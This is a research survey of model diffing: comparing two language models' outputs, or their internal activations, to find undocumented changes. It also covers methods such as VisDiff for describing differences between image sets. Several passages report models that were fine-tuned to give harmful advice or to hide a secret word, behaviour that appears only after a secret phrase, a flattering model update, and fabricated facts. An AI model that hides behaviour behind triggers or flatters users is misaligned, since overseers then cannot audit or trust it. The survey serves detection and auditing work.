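Benchmarks can show whether an updated language model has improved at what they measure, but not whether it has changed in ways nobody thought to test. *Model diffing* is the search for such changes, or for systematic differences between any two models. One way to do it is to compare a corpus of outputs from each model, which outsiders can do even when the developer keeps the model's internals secret.

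### Giving both models the same prompts

Researchers can easily give two language models the same prompts, so differences between the answers can't come from differences in what users asked. Researchers don't have this control over reviews of two airlines, for example, because the passengers write about different flights. The proposer can also read two answers to the same prompt side by side, which makes a difference in approach easier to notice than in two sets of unrelated texts.

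The held-out data has to contain new prompts, not just new answers to the same prompts. If the proposer sees some of a model's answers to a prompt, the model's other answers to that prompt are too similar to be a fair test. Pope and colleagues therefore keep all the answers to a prompt on the same side of the split.

Collecting only one answer per prompt hides differences in how varied each model's answers are. In an example from *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model repeatedly asked to invent a historical figure calls most of the characters "Elara". A judge who reads one pair of answers at a time can't notice this, because the name is unremarkable in any single biography.

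Reif and colleagues interviewed 13 researchers, who often sampled five to ten answers to get a general sense of a model but found long lists of text overwhelming. Reif and colleagues built GROVE, a tool that merges answers with shared wording into one branching diagram. In tests, online participants used the diagram to judge more accurately which of two sets of answers was more diverse, but they identified specific differences more accurately from a plain list.

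### VibeCheck

VibeCheck, the 2024 system by Dunlap and colleagues, describes differences as axes such as "formal to friendly" and finds them in rounds:

1. GPT-4o reads same-prompt pairs in batches of five, usually 20 pairs per round, and lists axes on which the two models' answers differ. It then merges similar axes.
2. Two cheaper models judge every pair in both orders, and the system drops axes on which they agree too little or find too small a difference.
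3. A logistic regression uses the scores on the remaining axes to predict which model wrote which answer.
4. GPT-4o reads pairs that the regression got wrong and looks for axes that aren't yet on the list.

The main test used Chatbot Arena votes on answers by Llama-3-70B and either GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, all now old models. *So What's the Vibe?* (Dunlap, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the VibeCheck paper, gives the full results. The axes distinguished the models with 68.7% accuracy after one round and 80.3% after three. Ten predefined axes, which GPT-4o wrote without seeing any answers, reached 72.1%. With 839 test pairs, the eight-point lead over these axes after three rounds is unlikely to be due to chance.

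VibeCheck's axes were no better than the predefined list at predicting which answer people preferred (59.3% accuracy against 61.1%). The two extra rounds didn't help either, since accuracy was 60.0% after the first round. VibeCheck found additional ways to recognise Llama, but these didn't help explain why people voted for it.

The models' win rates provide another useful comparison. If people prefer one model's answers 70% of the time, always betting on that model is right 70% of the time, without any axes. The last column shows how well this bet would have done:

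| Answers compared | Test pairs | Telling the models apart | Predicting preference | Betting on the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, all prompts | 839 | 80.3% | 59.3% | 50% |
| Chatbot Arena, science, maths and coding | 347 | 68.7% | 57.3% | 56% |
| Chatbot Arena, writing and chat | 277 | 77.2% | 62.0% | 57% |
| News summaries | 346 | 71.3% | 61.4% | 71% |
| Solutions to maths problems | 218 | 97.1% | 72.8% | 76% |
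| Image captions | 346 | 99.1% | 89.0% | 80% |

The axes predicted preferences less well than the bet did for summaries and maths problems, and only barely better for science, maths and coding prompts on Chatbot Arena. The largest gains were about nine points, for image captions and for all Chatbot Arena prompts together. Two language models, not people, gave the preferences for captions, summaries and maths problems.

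The axes are still informative as descriptions. Llama-3-70B used more bold and italic text, gave more examples, joked more and commented less on ethics than its rivals, and voters tended to like all of these traits. It also used "I", "we" and "you" three times as often. On the predefined axes, humour and emotional language were associated with winning on writing prompts and losing on technical ones. For the maths problems, Dunlap and colleagues used only questions that both GPT-4o and Llama-405B answered correctly. Llama-405B split even simple arithmetic into labelled steps and explained each one at length, and the judges preferred GPT-4o's shorter solutions 76% of the time.

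The VibeCheck paper compares the method with people, using an earlier study in which 200 annotators read answers by humans and by GPT-3.5 to the same questions. The annotators observed ten differences, and VibeCheck's top ten axes covered eight of them. Two of the eight matches are loose. For example, the paper matches the axis "includes disclaimers about advice limitations" to the observation that GPT refuses questions outside its knowledge. Three of the ten axes also repeat the same observation, that GPT's answers are longer and more detailed.

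VibeCheck missed that GPT may make up facts, and that it sticks strictly to the question while people drift to other topics. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o was poor at judging weaknesses it shares with GPT-3.5. Recognising a made-up fact also takes knowledge of the subject, which a model can't get from comparing two answers.

Running VibeCheck again can produce different axes. Checking them also takes many judgments. Ten axes and 839 pairs, with two judges seeing each pair in both orders, require 33,560.

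### Clusters of remarks or SAE features

Kempf and colleagues adapted VibeCheck's approach and compared it with the SAE method of Jiang and colleagues. They gave pairs of models the same 1,000 WildChat prompts. Their version of VibeCheck works as follows:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each pair of answers and lists the differences, noting which model shows each one more strongly.
2. A program replaces both models' names with the same placeholder, so that "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" look alike. It then clusters the remarks by meaning.
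3. Gemini summarises each cluster as one description.
4. The program assigns the description to whichever model most of the remarks named. If neither model has at least 65% of the remarks, it drops the cluster.

The SAE method looks for features that are active more often in one model's answers than in the other's. Kempf and colleagues changed it to give the reader model the prompt as well. Without the prompt, "Yes, you should do it" would look the same whether the user had asked about helping a friend or hurting one. They also asked for 40 descriptions instead of 10, to get about as many as clustering produces.

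For both methods, Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged which of two answers fitted a description better, or whether neither did. It saw each pair in one random order and judged up to ten descriptions at once, so 40 descriptions on 500 pairs take 2,000 calls. This is much cheaper than VibeCheck's procedure but noisier, because a judge that favours whichever answer comes first will sometimes pick an answer when it should have said "neither". VibeCheck can detect this because it judges each pair again with the order swapped.

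### Frequency and accuracy

Jiang and colleagues scored a description by how much more often a judge found it in one model's answers than in the other's. Kempf and colleagues object that this mixes two properties, which they measure separately on 500 held-out prompts. The *frequency* f is the share of pairs for which the judge picks one of the two answers instead of "neither". The *accuracy* acc is the share of those picks that name the expected model. The judge is then right on f × acc of all pairs and wrong on f × (1 − acc), so the difference is

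combined score = f × acc − f × (1 − acc) = f(2acc − 1)

One description of the model fine-tuned on risky financial advice was that it "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful". This description had a frequency of 3.4% and an accuracy of 100%, so its combined score was 0.034 × (2 × 1 − 1) = 0.034. A description that applied to every pair but named the right model only 51.7% of the time would have the same score, since 1 × (2 × 0.517 − 1) = 0.034.

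On 500 pairs, a frequency of 3.4% is 17 pairs, and the judge named the right model in all 17. Random guessing would do this about once in 130,000 tries, whereas an accuracy of 51.7% on all 500 pairs is about what guessing would give. VibeCheck ranks axes by the same kind of average and drops those below 0.05, so at these rates it would have dropped the harmful-advice axis, the most important finding about this model.

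Frequency measures how often the judge picks one of the two answers instead of "neither", not how often a behaviour occurs. If both answers contain a table, the judge should normally answer "neither" to "uses tables", however common tables are. The judge's instructions also required it to try several tie-breakers before answering "neither", which probably raises frequency and lowers accuracy for vague descriptions.

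Two further measures concern whether a description is worth reading. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4 rated each one from 1 to 5 for *interestingness*, meaning how valuable it would be if true, and for *abstraction*, from single words or punctuation marks up to general tendencies. Kempf and colleagues averaged the three ratings. The table gives examples, some in shortened form, with combined scores calculated from the published figures:

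| Description | Method | Accuracy | Frequency | Combined score | Interestingness | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained on risky financial advice* | | | | | | |
| gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | clusters | 100% | 3.4% | 0.03 | 2.67 | 5.0 |
| gives much shorter answers | clusters | 94.2% | 82.6% | 0.73 | 1.67 | 4.0 |
| gives potentially harmful advice as a simple or overconfident solution | SAE | 96.5% | 17.2% | 0.16 | 4.33 | 5.0 |
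| uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful acts | SAE | 91.1% | 9.0% | 0.07 | 4.33 | 3.33 |
| *Trained to assume a female user* | | | | | | |
| often states false or made-up information | clusters | 72.0% | 26.5% | 0.12 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| *Preview version of Gemini* | | | | | | |
| uses tables to organise information | clusters | 96.5% | 11.4% | 0.11 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| uses more table syntax, such as pipes and hyphens | SAE | 95.7% | 9.2% | 0.08 | 1.0 | 1.33 |

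The interestingness ratings look unreliable. The raters gave 4.33 to a description about connecting words such as "as" and "or" in harmful sentences, but only 2.67 to the plain statement that the model gives harmful advice. A safety team would surely want to read the plain statement first. Kempf and colleagues consider the ratings useful only for ranking.

### Three comparisons

The model in the first comparison was a version of Qwen 2.5 7B. Both methods found that it gave harmful advice. Only clustering detected the shorter answers, and it also showed that the model had started to make up facts. The SAE method found that the model promoted aggressive, rapid-growth strategies, often in business or finance, which was closer to the subject of the training data.

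Neither method detected that a fine-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B assumed its user was a woman. Both instead reported side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and more repetitive answers. The fine-tuning had worked, since the model assumed a female user when asked what to wear to a wedding. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to reveal this assumption. Kempf and colleagues sampled 200 answers from each model to each of these 57 prompts. Both models assumed a female user in less than 7% of answers, with no significant difference. A larger test with 513 suitable prompts also found no significant difference.

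The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was not reliable enough to detect a behaviour as subtle as assuming that the user is female. Two answers about packing for Morocco advised modest clothing "especially for women", but it labelled only one as making this assumption. On English prompts, it found the assumption more often in the original model's answers, while a newer Gemini judge found it more often in the fine-tuned model's.

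The last pair, the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a 2025 preview of its successor, had no planted difference. Both methods found that the preview used more tables, and the researchers confirmed this by counting. The share of answers with a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. This increase of 13.2 percentage points is close to the 11.4% of pairs in which the judge found a difference. The share with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%.

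Most descriptions of the two Gemini versions were less reliable than the one about tables. Their average accuracy was 63.4% for clustering and 72.3% for the SAE method, compared with over 87% for both methods on the fine-tuned models. Two releases of the same product probably differ less than a model and a version of it trained to misbehave, so the Gemini figures may better indicate the accuracy a developer could expect when checking an update.

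### Does the sparse autoencoder help?

Jiang and colleagues reported that SAEs found larger differences than language-model methods at lower cost, but Kempf and colleagues found the two approaches about equal in accuracy, frequency and interestingness. Their language-model method, which used clustering, gave more abstract descriptions, with average abstraction ratings of 3.8 to 4.3 against 2.4 to 3.5 for the SAE method. When the judge checked descriptions on the data that had produced them, it usually accepted more of those from the clustering method.

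These results conflict less than they seem to. The SAE's clearest advantage in the earlier paper came from comparing one model with nine others, whereas Kempf and colleagues compared only two models at a time and didn't report costs. They also improved the language-model method, and Jiang and colleagues had already noticed that SAE descriptions tend to be more specific. The two papers share an author, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. For comparing two models, clustering remarks is simpler and seems to lose little, unless the user particularly wants to know about wording and formatting.

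Kempf and colleagues also tried a third method, which requires the probabilities that each model assigns to the next token. It finds the points in an answer where these probabilities differ most between the two models, then has each model continue the answer from each point 20 times. Most of the differences were again in formatting, such as headings in place of bold text. The repeated sampling could also show differences in how much each model's continuations varied. At one point in an answer about a faulty computer mouse, the stable Gemini model wrote nearly the same heading in 18 of 20 continuations, while the preview's headings varied.

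### Differences that the prompts don't reveal

A comparison of outputs only covers the prompts in it. Pope and colleagues showed how much this matters with a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. They proposed descriptions using three sets of prompts and tested each on held-out answers:

| Prompts | Descriptions proposed | Passed, average of three runs |
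|---|---|---|
| Statements about personality and values | 135 | 0 |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions | 15 | 0.7 |
| Openings of texts, mostly about particular people and things | 50 | 10 |

The first set showed no side effects from forgetting Harry Potter, but the third set showed that the model more often left blanks or gave people the wrong profession. The effect was weak. Even with the best of these descriptions, a judge had only a 64% chance of ranking an answer from one model above an answer from the other.

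The empty result on the first set also shows that the method doesn't invent differences every time it is asked for them. Proposing and testing cost about $0.09 per description, so all 200 would cost roughly $18, which makes it affordable to try several sets of prompts.

The same study also edited ten facts directly in the weights of Llama 3 8B, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. As a side effect, the edited model brought up politics in response to unrelated prompts and described entertainers as political figures, often with links to Albania or the Soviet Union. A standard personality test based only on "yes" or "no" answers had shown almost no change.

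Choosing better prompts requires some idea of what to look for. Kempf and colleagues could select prompts that might reveal an assumption about gender because they already knew about it. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for has to rely on broad collections such as WildChat, which are poor at revealing rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one case, but less than a 1% chance of including at least five. A single odd answer is unlikely to form a cluster. The sample will almost certainly miss a behaviour that appears only after a secret phrase.

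Comparing the models' internal activations can reveal differences that outputs don't, if the weights are available. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used a pair of networks: one describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. They gave the same input to a model and its fine-tuned version, subtracted one activation from the other and put the difference into words. For most of the models that had learned to hide a secret word, at least some of the descriptions named it, even though the prompts were unrelated to it. The most informative activations came before the user's prompt, so the method didn't need the fine-tuned model to write anything. The method did less well on three models trained on harmful advice. A language model graded its explanations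 2.67 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.80 for an agent that could only send prompts to both models, and 3.55 for the best other method that used activations. The descriptions were mostly about genre and format, and often mentioned the harmful subject only briefly or not at all.

### Use by laboratories and evaluators

Laboratories are interested in model diffing, but there is little public evidence that they use it to check their own new models. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a project from its fellowship programme that compares the internal features of two models, even models with different architectures. In all five runs, the tool found a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that matched the Chinese Communist Party's positions and was absent from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers suppressed this feature, Qwen discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally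 refuses to do.

A single comparison can return thousands of features, of which perhaps only a small fraction matter. The accompanying paper, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), presents the method as a first step that needs rigorous validation by other means. The project used only models with public weights, and Anthropic said in March 2026 that it had not yet applied the method to frontier models. Anthropic suggested that such a tool might have caught the flattery that appeared in an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, but nobody has reported testing this on the versions before and after the update.

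*Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) likewise notes that there are few public cases in which explanations from interpretability tools helped debug a model. The Gemini comparison by Kempf and colleagues is one of the few published examples of an output-only method finding undocumented changes in a commercial model. They recommend such comparisons for pre-release checks and for outside testers, but consider the method too little tested to serve as a safety audit by itself.

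## Describing differences between sets of images

The same two steps, proposing and checking, work for images. But the proposer has to see the images or be told what is in them, and the verifier has to match a phrase to a picture. Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, built VisDiff, which does both with existing models:

1. BLIP-2, an image-captioning model, writes a short caption for each of 20 random images from set A and 20 from set B.
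2. GPT-4 reads the 40 captions and lists ten phrases that should fit A better than B. The system repeats this on new samples until it has 30 candidates.
3. A model called CLIP scores every candidate on all the images. The system drops candidates that show no significant difference and ranks the rest.

### How CLIP scores a phrase

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, turns an image or a phrase into an embedding. OpenAI trained it to give an image and its caption embeddings that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between an image's embedding and a phrase's measures how well the phrase fits the image.

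VisDiff scores a phrase by how well its similarities separate the two sets, because a cosine of 0.25 doesn't show whether a phrase is true of an image, and typical values differ from phrase to phrase. Suppose three images from A have similarities of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.22 to "people posing for a picture", and three from B have 0.26, 0.21 and 0.20. The image from A has the higher similarity in eight of the nine possible A–B pairs, so the phrase scores 8/9, or 0.89. This score is an AUC, and it is the same classification accuracy as in the 2022 text system, with CLIP similarity determining which of two images fits the phrase better.

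CLIP takes little compute because it processes each image and each phrase only once. With 30 phrases and 2,000 images, it needs 2,030 runs, while a verifier that answers yes or no for every pair of phrase and image would need 60,000.

### VisDiffBench

To test the system, the researchers built VisDiffBench, which has 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. GPT-4 wrote 150 pairs of phrases at three levels of difficulty, and the researchers downloaded the first 100 Bing results for each phrase. The other 37 pairs compare ordinary photographs with variants such as sketches or scenes at dusk. GPT-4 marks each answer 1, 0.5 or 0, and its marks correlated at 0.80 with the average marks of four people.

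On the 50 hardest pairs, such as salmon sushi and tuna sushi, VisDiff scored 61% for its top answer and 80% for the best of its top five. Across all 187 pairs, the scores come to about 75% and 90%. People who wrote down differences between the same sets, usually one or two per pair, matched the reference answer 76% of the time.

The researchers also tried other proposers and rankers:

| Proposer works from | Ranking by | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard, top five |
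|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| captions | CLIP | 88% | 75% | 61% | 80% |
| images in one grid, GPT-4V | CLIP | 95% | 75% | 57% | 74% |
| images in one grid, LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP | 71% | 39% | 28% | 43% |
| averaged image embeddings | CLIP | 48% | 13% | 12% | 23% |
| captions | yes/no answers about images | 78% | 58% | 38% | 62% |
| captions | yes/no answers about captions | 60% | 49% | 31% | 61% |

The embedding version subtracts B's average embedding from A's and uses BLIP-2 to put the result into words. This works when A has something B lacks. For example, subtracting photographs from clip art leaves "clip art", but subtracting dog from cat has no obvious meaning.

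A poor ranker can be worse than none. On the hard pairs, GPT-4's own order scored 54% without any ranking step, while ranking by LLaVA-1.5's yes/no answers scored 38%. The four-point gap between captions and GPT-4V on these pairs is only two pairs out of 50, so it is weak evidence of which is better.

The benchmark differences are as strong as possible, since each is meant to hold for all of A and none of B. When the researchers swapped 30% of the images between the sets, which reduces V to 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, accuracy on the hard pairs fell from 63% to 49%.

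### ImageNet and memorable photographs

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs for training and testing image classifiers. In 2019, other researchers built ImageNetV2 by closely following the original procedure. Classifiers trained on ImageNet were still 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set, and nobody fully understood why. VisDiff's top description of ImageNetV2 was "photos taken from Instagram". For example, ImageNetV2's pictures of dining tables showed more people posing.

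People uploaded the ImageNetV2 photographs to Flickr, not Instagram, so the phrase probably describes a style. The dates fit this reading, because the uploads are from 2012 to 2014, when Instagram was growing fast, and the ImageNet photographs are older. Dunlap and colleagues suggest that this shift may explain the drop in accuracy. However, in a separate test on ImageNet, two standard classifiers were only about three points less accurate on photographs with people in them, so the presence of more people could explain only a small part of the drop.

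VisDiff can also help with questions outside machine learning. The LaMem dataset scores photographs by how well people remember having seen them. The most memorable quarter more often showed people, close-ups and humour, and the least memorable quarter more often showed landscapes and city views.

Zhong and colleagues studied the same dataset with their classification model, which fitted six predicates together. It associated tranquil scenes with forgettable images, and specific emotions or expressions with memorable ones. Both analyses are consistent with earlier research on memorability. But Zhong and colleagues replaced every image with its caption, so even the verifier received only text.

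### What captions lose and what CLIP ranks badly

Captions often leave out the detail that distinguishes two sets of images. BLIP-2's captions of cupcakes were too generic to show that one set had buttercream and the other fondant. Switching to LLaVA-1.5, whose captions were almost ten times as long, lowered accuracy on the hard pairs from 61% to 51%. GPT-4 also sometimes described the captions instead of the images, as in "repetition of 'bonsai' in the caption".

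Newer models lose information in this way too. *CaptionQA* (2025) tested models on questions about images, then had them answer the same questions from their own captions. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 16% for strong commercial models and by 32% for one small open model.

One remedy is to ask about particular details. In *ImageSet2Text* (Riccio, Galati and colleagues, 2025), a language model asks a question about ten random images, such as which colours appear in the desert. It turns the answers into a general claim, which the system keeps if it fits at least 80% of the set according to CLIP. The result guides the next question. Using these descriptions in place of captions raised VisDiff's score on the hard pairs from 61% to 66%, a gain of two or three pairs.

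CLIP judges position poorly, so it often ranks descriptions like "a plant to the left of the couch" too low, and small changes in wording can change its scores considerably. When the sets showed birds and aeroplanes, it ranked "images of seagulls in flight" above "birds in flight". The VisDiff researchers attribute this to outliers, but an AUC depends only on the order of the similarities, so a few extreme values hardly affect it. A more likely reason is that almost any bird looks more like a seagull than an aeroplane does. The seagull description can therefore separate the sets almost perfectly even if few of the birds are seagulls. A yes-or-no verifier would give it a low V in that case.

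Poor ranking can greatly lower scores, as a test on chest X-rays shows. In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 57 pairs of X-ray sets with differences that radiologists had approved. VisDiff's top answer scored 2%. With captions from a model trained on X-rays, the top answer scored 10%, while the best answer anywhere in the list scored 78%. Replacing CLIP with a version trained on X-rays raised the top answer's score to 29% and left the score for the whole list at 78%, which shows that ordinary CLIP had been ranking good answers too low.

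The full system reached 47%. Most of the remaining gain came from feeding the best candidates back to the proposer for further rounds. Showing the proposer the images as well as the captions added the equivalent of two correct pairs, and zooming in on parts of the images added one, so either gain could be due to chance.

### Models that read many images

GPT-4V did not need captions, but it had to read 40 images combined into one picture. Later models accept many separate images. *Visual Chronicles* (Deng, Peng et al., 2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to find how New York and San Francisco changed between 2011 and 2023, based on 20 million Google Street View images of each city.

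Gemini could take in at most about 8,000 images at once. When the researchers gave it random samples of that size, it found fewer than ten trends in total, mostly very common ones such as scaffolding going up. So they gave it a short series of photographs of one place at a time and asked what had changed. It listed about three million changes per city, and a program grouped similar ones into possible trends.

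To compare ways of checking these trends, people labelled 2,000 pairs of a change and a trend as matching or not. The measure was average precision, which is 100% if every true match ranks above every false one. Gemini scored 87%, a text-embedding model 73%, CLIP 55% and random guessing 48%. CLIP may have looked better in VisDiff partly because it was compared there with LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker model than Gemini.

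Checking 200 trends against three million changes would have taken 64 copies of Gemini 380 days. The researchers instead used text embeddings to find the 1,500 changes closest to each trend, and accepted the trend if Gemini confirmed at least 500 of them. This took under five hours, and in tests it agreed with exhaustive checking at least 94% of the time. The method can show that a trend is common, but comparing two periods still requires counts for both. In San Francisco, for example, where the city had repainted its Central Freeway, the system found 481 cases of overpass supports painted blue since 2020 and five before.

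### Differences in driving data

A photograph from a car's camera may show dozens of vehicles and people, so a description of the whole scene can easily miss a difference in one kind of object. In *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026) therefore cut out each object with some of its surroundings, draw a red box around it and compare objects of the same kind, such as pedestrians in two cities.

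Their benchmark has 320 pairs of image sets. Of these, 180 come from web searches, 60 from labelled objects in three driving datasets, and 80 from objects in the same datasets that CLIP matched to a phrase. The method follows VisDiff but uses newer open models. Qwen3-VL proposes descriptions from 20 images per set, and SigLIP 2, a model of the same type as CLIP, ranks them. In a one-step version, Qwen3-VL reads 100 images per set and ranks its own descriptions. The table shows the scores for the top answer:

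| Method | Web images | Labelled objects | Objects chosen by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads images, then ranking | 73% | 56% | 64% |
| Reads captions, then ranking | 70% | 60% | 63% |
| Averaged embeddings, then ranking | 33% | 20% | 41% |
| Reads and ranks images in one step | 64% | 53% | 49% |

Reading images directly was about as accurate as using captions, and simpler. The one-step version came close on the labelled objects but was 15 points behind on those chosen by CLIP. Truetsch and colleagues think this is because the sets chosen by CLIP contain more images that don't fit. SigLIP 2 may also have an advantage on sets that a similar model selected.

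OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored the answers 1, 0.5 or 0. To check it, the researchers scored over 1,000 descriptions by hand, and their scores matched the model's for 80.3% of them. The average difference was 0.104, so nearly all the disagreements must have been by 0.5, with the scores differing by a full point for only about 1% of the descriptions. These descriptions came from VisDiffBench, so the model may be more or less reliable at scoring descriptions of traffic scenes.

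Rare differences remain a serious problem. When the researchers added similar images without the difference to both sets, accuracy held up until these made up about half of each set, then fell quickly. A safety engineer may care about much rarer things. In one of the driving datasets, only 42 of the 784,444 labeled vehicles are ambulances. About one in a thousand random samples of 20 vehicles would include an ambulance, so the proposer would almost never be given one, and better ranking wouldn't help.

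The one-step version also reported differences that no longer existed. When the researchers shuffled the two sets together completely, it still named the original difference in 35% of cases, probably because it could recognise two kinds of image in the mixture. VisDiff scored close to zero in the same kind of test because its ranking step compares averages over the full sets and removes differences that aren't significant.

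The researchers compared images of pedestrians in Singapore and Boston as a practical example. They found support for all of the top eight descriptions of Singapore in the dataset's labels or in outside sources. Five concerned construction work, which could matter to a company moving its cars there from Boston. But three of the eight had AUC scores between 0.54 and 0.55, so they barely help to tell which city a pedestrian is in. Some of the support was also indirect. For example, the researchers supported "people wearing t-shirts" by noting that Singapore is warmer, which makes the description plausible, but they didn't count t-shirts in the images.

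### Differences that appear only for some prompts

Like language models, image generators can be compared by giving them the same prompts. VisDiff found that version 2 of the image generator Stable Diffusion produced more pictures with frames or borders than version 1. A simple line-detection program supported this, finding long white lines in 13.6% of version 2's images and 5.4% of version 1's.

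Because VisDiff averages over all prompts, it can miss a difference that only a few of them bring out. Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models*, built CompCon to find both the visual difference and the kind of prompt that causes it. For example, the generator PixArt tends to add flames when a prompt expresses strong emotion, but SDXL-Lightning doesn't. CompCon works as follows:

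1. For each of 50 prompts, GPT-4o looks at both generators' images and lists what appears more in the first generator's.
2. For each item on the list, such as "flames", CLIP finds the prompts where the first generator's images match it clearly better than the second's.
3. GPT-4o reads 25 of these prompts and 25 others, and describes what sets the first group apart.
4. GPT-4o writes 25 new prompts that fit this description without mentioning flames. Both generators draw them, and CLIP measures how many show the difference.
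5. The system adds the new prompts to its collection and repeats the last two steps. It keeps the description with the highest share of successful prompts.

Testing a description on new prompts shows whether it predicts anything, and a fixed set of photographs doesn't allow such a test. But the score measures how reliably prompts that fit a description produce the effect, not how many of the prompts that produce the effect fit the description. If "despairing opera singers" produced flames every time, it would score higher than "strong emotions", even if "strong emotions" covered far more of the prompts that produce flames.

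The researchers tested CompCon on 60 planted differences, such as neon colours in serene scenes. They generated both sets of images with the same generator, adding the feature to one of the two prompts. In each case, 50 prompts showed the difference and 200 did not. CompCon's top answer for the visual feature scored 0.60, compared with 0.47 for VisDiff. The gap was narrower when the best of five answers counted, with CompCon scoring 0.68 and VisDiff 0.62. CompCon's top description of the prompts scored 0.59 after one round and 0.64 after five. A list of typical words scored 0.40.

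In comparisons of real image generators, CompCon found that PixArt drew wet streets for prompts about sadness or emptiness in cities, and that Stable Diffusion 3.5 showed more African American people in media and communication jobs. The researchers chose CLIP's cut-offs for these comparisons by looking at the prompts it flagged, so the results depend partly on their judgment. Finding the visual differences cost about $0.50 in GPT-4o fees, and each round of describing the prompts added about $0.02.

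## Vague, trivial and repeated descriptions

A description can pass a statistical check on thousands of held-out texts and still tell the user almost nothing. This happens in at least four ways:

| Problem | Texts compared | Description |
|---|---|---|
| True by construction | essays with high and low marks | "achieves higher scores" |
| Off the user's question | convincing and unconvincing essays, to learn about writing style | "argues for abortion" |
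| Too loose to apply consistently | two models' answers | "is more engaging" |
| Repeats another description | airline reviews with low and high ratings | "mentions the staff being rude and unhelpful", listed with "mentions the rude and unprofessional attitude of the staff" |

A better verifier would catch only the vague descriptions, because trivial and repeated ones can be true. Ranking by V can make these two problems worse. The property that the user sorted the texts by separates them best, so a description that restates it will rank near the top. Two paraphrases have nearly the same V, so they rank next to each other, and a user who asks for five descriptions could get the same finding five times.

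### Relevance, novelty and significance

In their 2023 paper, Zhong and colleagues rated how much a description would tell the user if it were true. They gave 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three qualities. Relevance is how directly the description addresses the goal. Novelty is how hard it would be to think of in about five minutes without reading the texts. Significance is how much the user would gain from learning it. Their instructions included these examples:

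| Points | Relevance, for a student asking which writing style convinces | Novelty, for an airline manager reading bad reviews | Significance, for a retailer reading bad reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | writes in first person | mentions a language barrier with the crew | says the wrench is missing |
| 1 | uses the word "I" | complains about the crew | asks for a more durable product |
| 0 | argues for abortion | contains more negative language | accuses the team of pushing out a bad product |

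If a retailer learns that unhappy customers are complaining about a missing wrench, it can add the wrench to the box. It already knows that unhappy customers think the product is bad, so a description that repeats this doesn't help it decide what to fix.

The researchers used these ratings to test whether stating a goal helps. They took 100 problems, and for each one drew two of GPT-3's proposals made with the goal in the prompt and two made without it. Three of them then rated all 400 proposals without knowing which were which. With the goal, 79% of the ratings for relevance were 2 and 12% were 0. Without it, 52% were 2 and 32% were 0. The averages for all three qualities were:

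| | With goal | Without goal | Kappa between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.68 | 1.20 | 0.56 |
| Novelty | 1.24 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| Significance | 1.56 | 1.05 | 0.46 |

The raters agreed only moderately, and least about novelty, but each of them gave higher ratings to the proposals the model made when given the goal. The higher novelty ratings are a little surprising, since a goal might have led the model to the most obvious ideas about the subject.

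The apparent benefit of the goal depends on who does the rating. Crowd workers gave an average relevance of 1.56 with the goal and 1.44 without it, a much smaller gap than in the researchers' ratings. Their ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the researchers', compared with 0.45 for GPT-4's. The crowd workers may have been careless or had a different idea of relevance. The researchers were judging their own system, though they rated blind, and they had no expertise in most of the subjects outside machine learning. They doubted that any written instructions could replace the judgment of people who work in a field.

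These are also ratings of raw proposals, many of which a verifier would reject. The raters assumed every proposal was true and ignored the size of the difference, V. Zhong and colleagues point out that if news from 2008 "discusses the economy" more often than news from 2007, the difference matters far more when V is 0.99 than when it is 0.0000001.

### How a loose phrase gets a high score

Even a plain phrase can be ambiguous when someone has to apply it. For example, it is unclear whether "mentions people" is true of "I woke up this morning", because the phrase is plural and the sentence mentions only one person. Zhong and colleagues suggest having a model rewrite such phrases, in this case as "mentions one or more humans".

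"Is more engaging" is harder to repair because it could mean several different things. The proposer may have produced it because one model asks users questions. The verifier may apply it to whichever answer is better written, and a reader may then take it to mean that the model is entertaining. Each step seems reasonable, but nobody has checked the reader's conclusion.

Language models sometimes give loose words meanings that people don't expect. Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, looked for pairs of words that change a model's writing in similar ways when people would expect them not to. They estimated each word's effect from the model's internal gradients, asked three annotators about each suspicious pair, and kept only the pairs on which all three agreed. When they asked Llama 3 8B for "enthusiastic" writing,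 a judge found the result more dishonest than an ordinary version 97% of the time. When the model edited its own text to be more "humorous", the result was more demeaning every time. The study tested only the writing of small models from 2023 and 2024, not their judgments. But Jones and colleagues warn that a model with the same associations might also accept a dishonest text as an enthusiastic one.

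A verifier's general impression of a text can also influence its answer about one quality, which psychologists call a *halo effect*. If one corpus is better written, such a verifier will rate it as more engaging, more thoughtful and more professional, and all three descriptions will get a high V. Dunlap and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own results, which is that people may prefer a model because it is accurate, and accurate answers may happen to seem more engaging.

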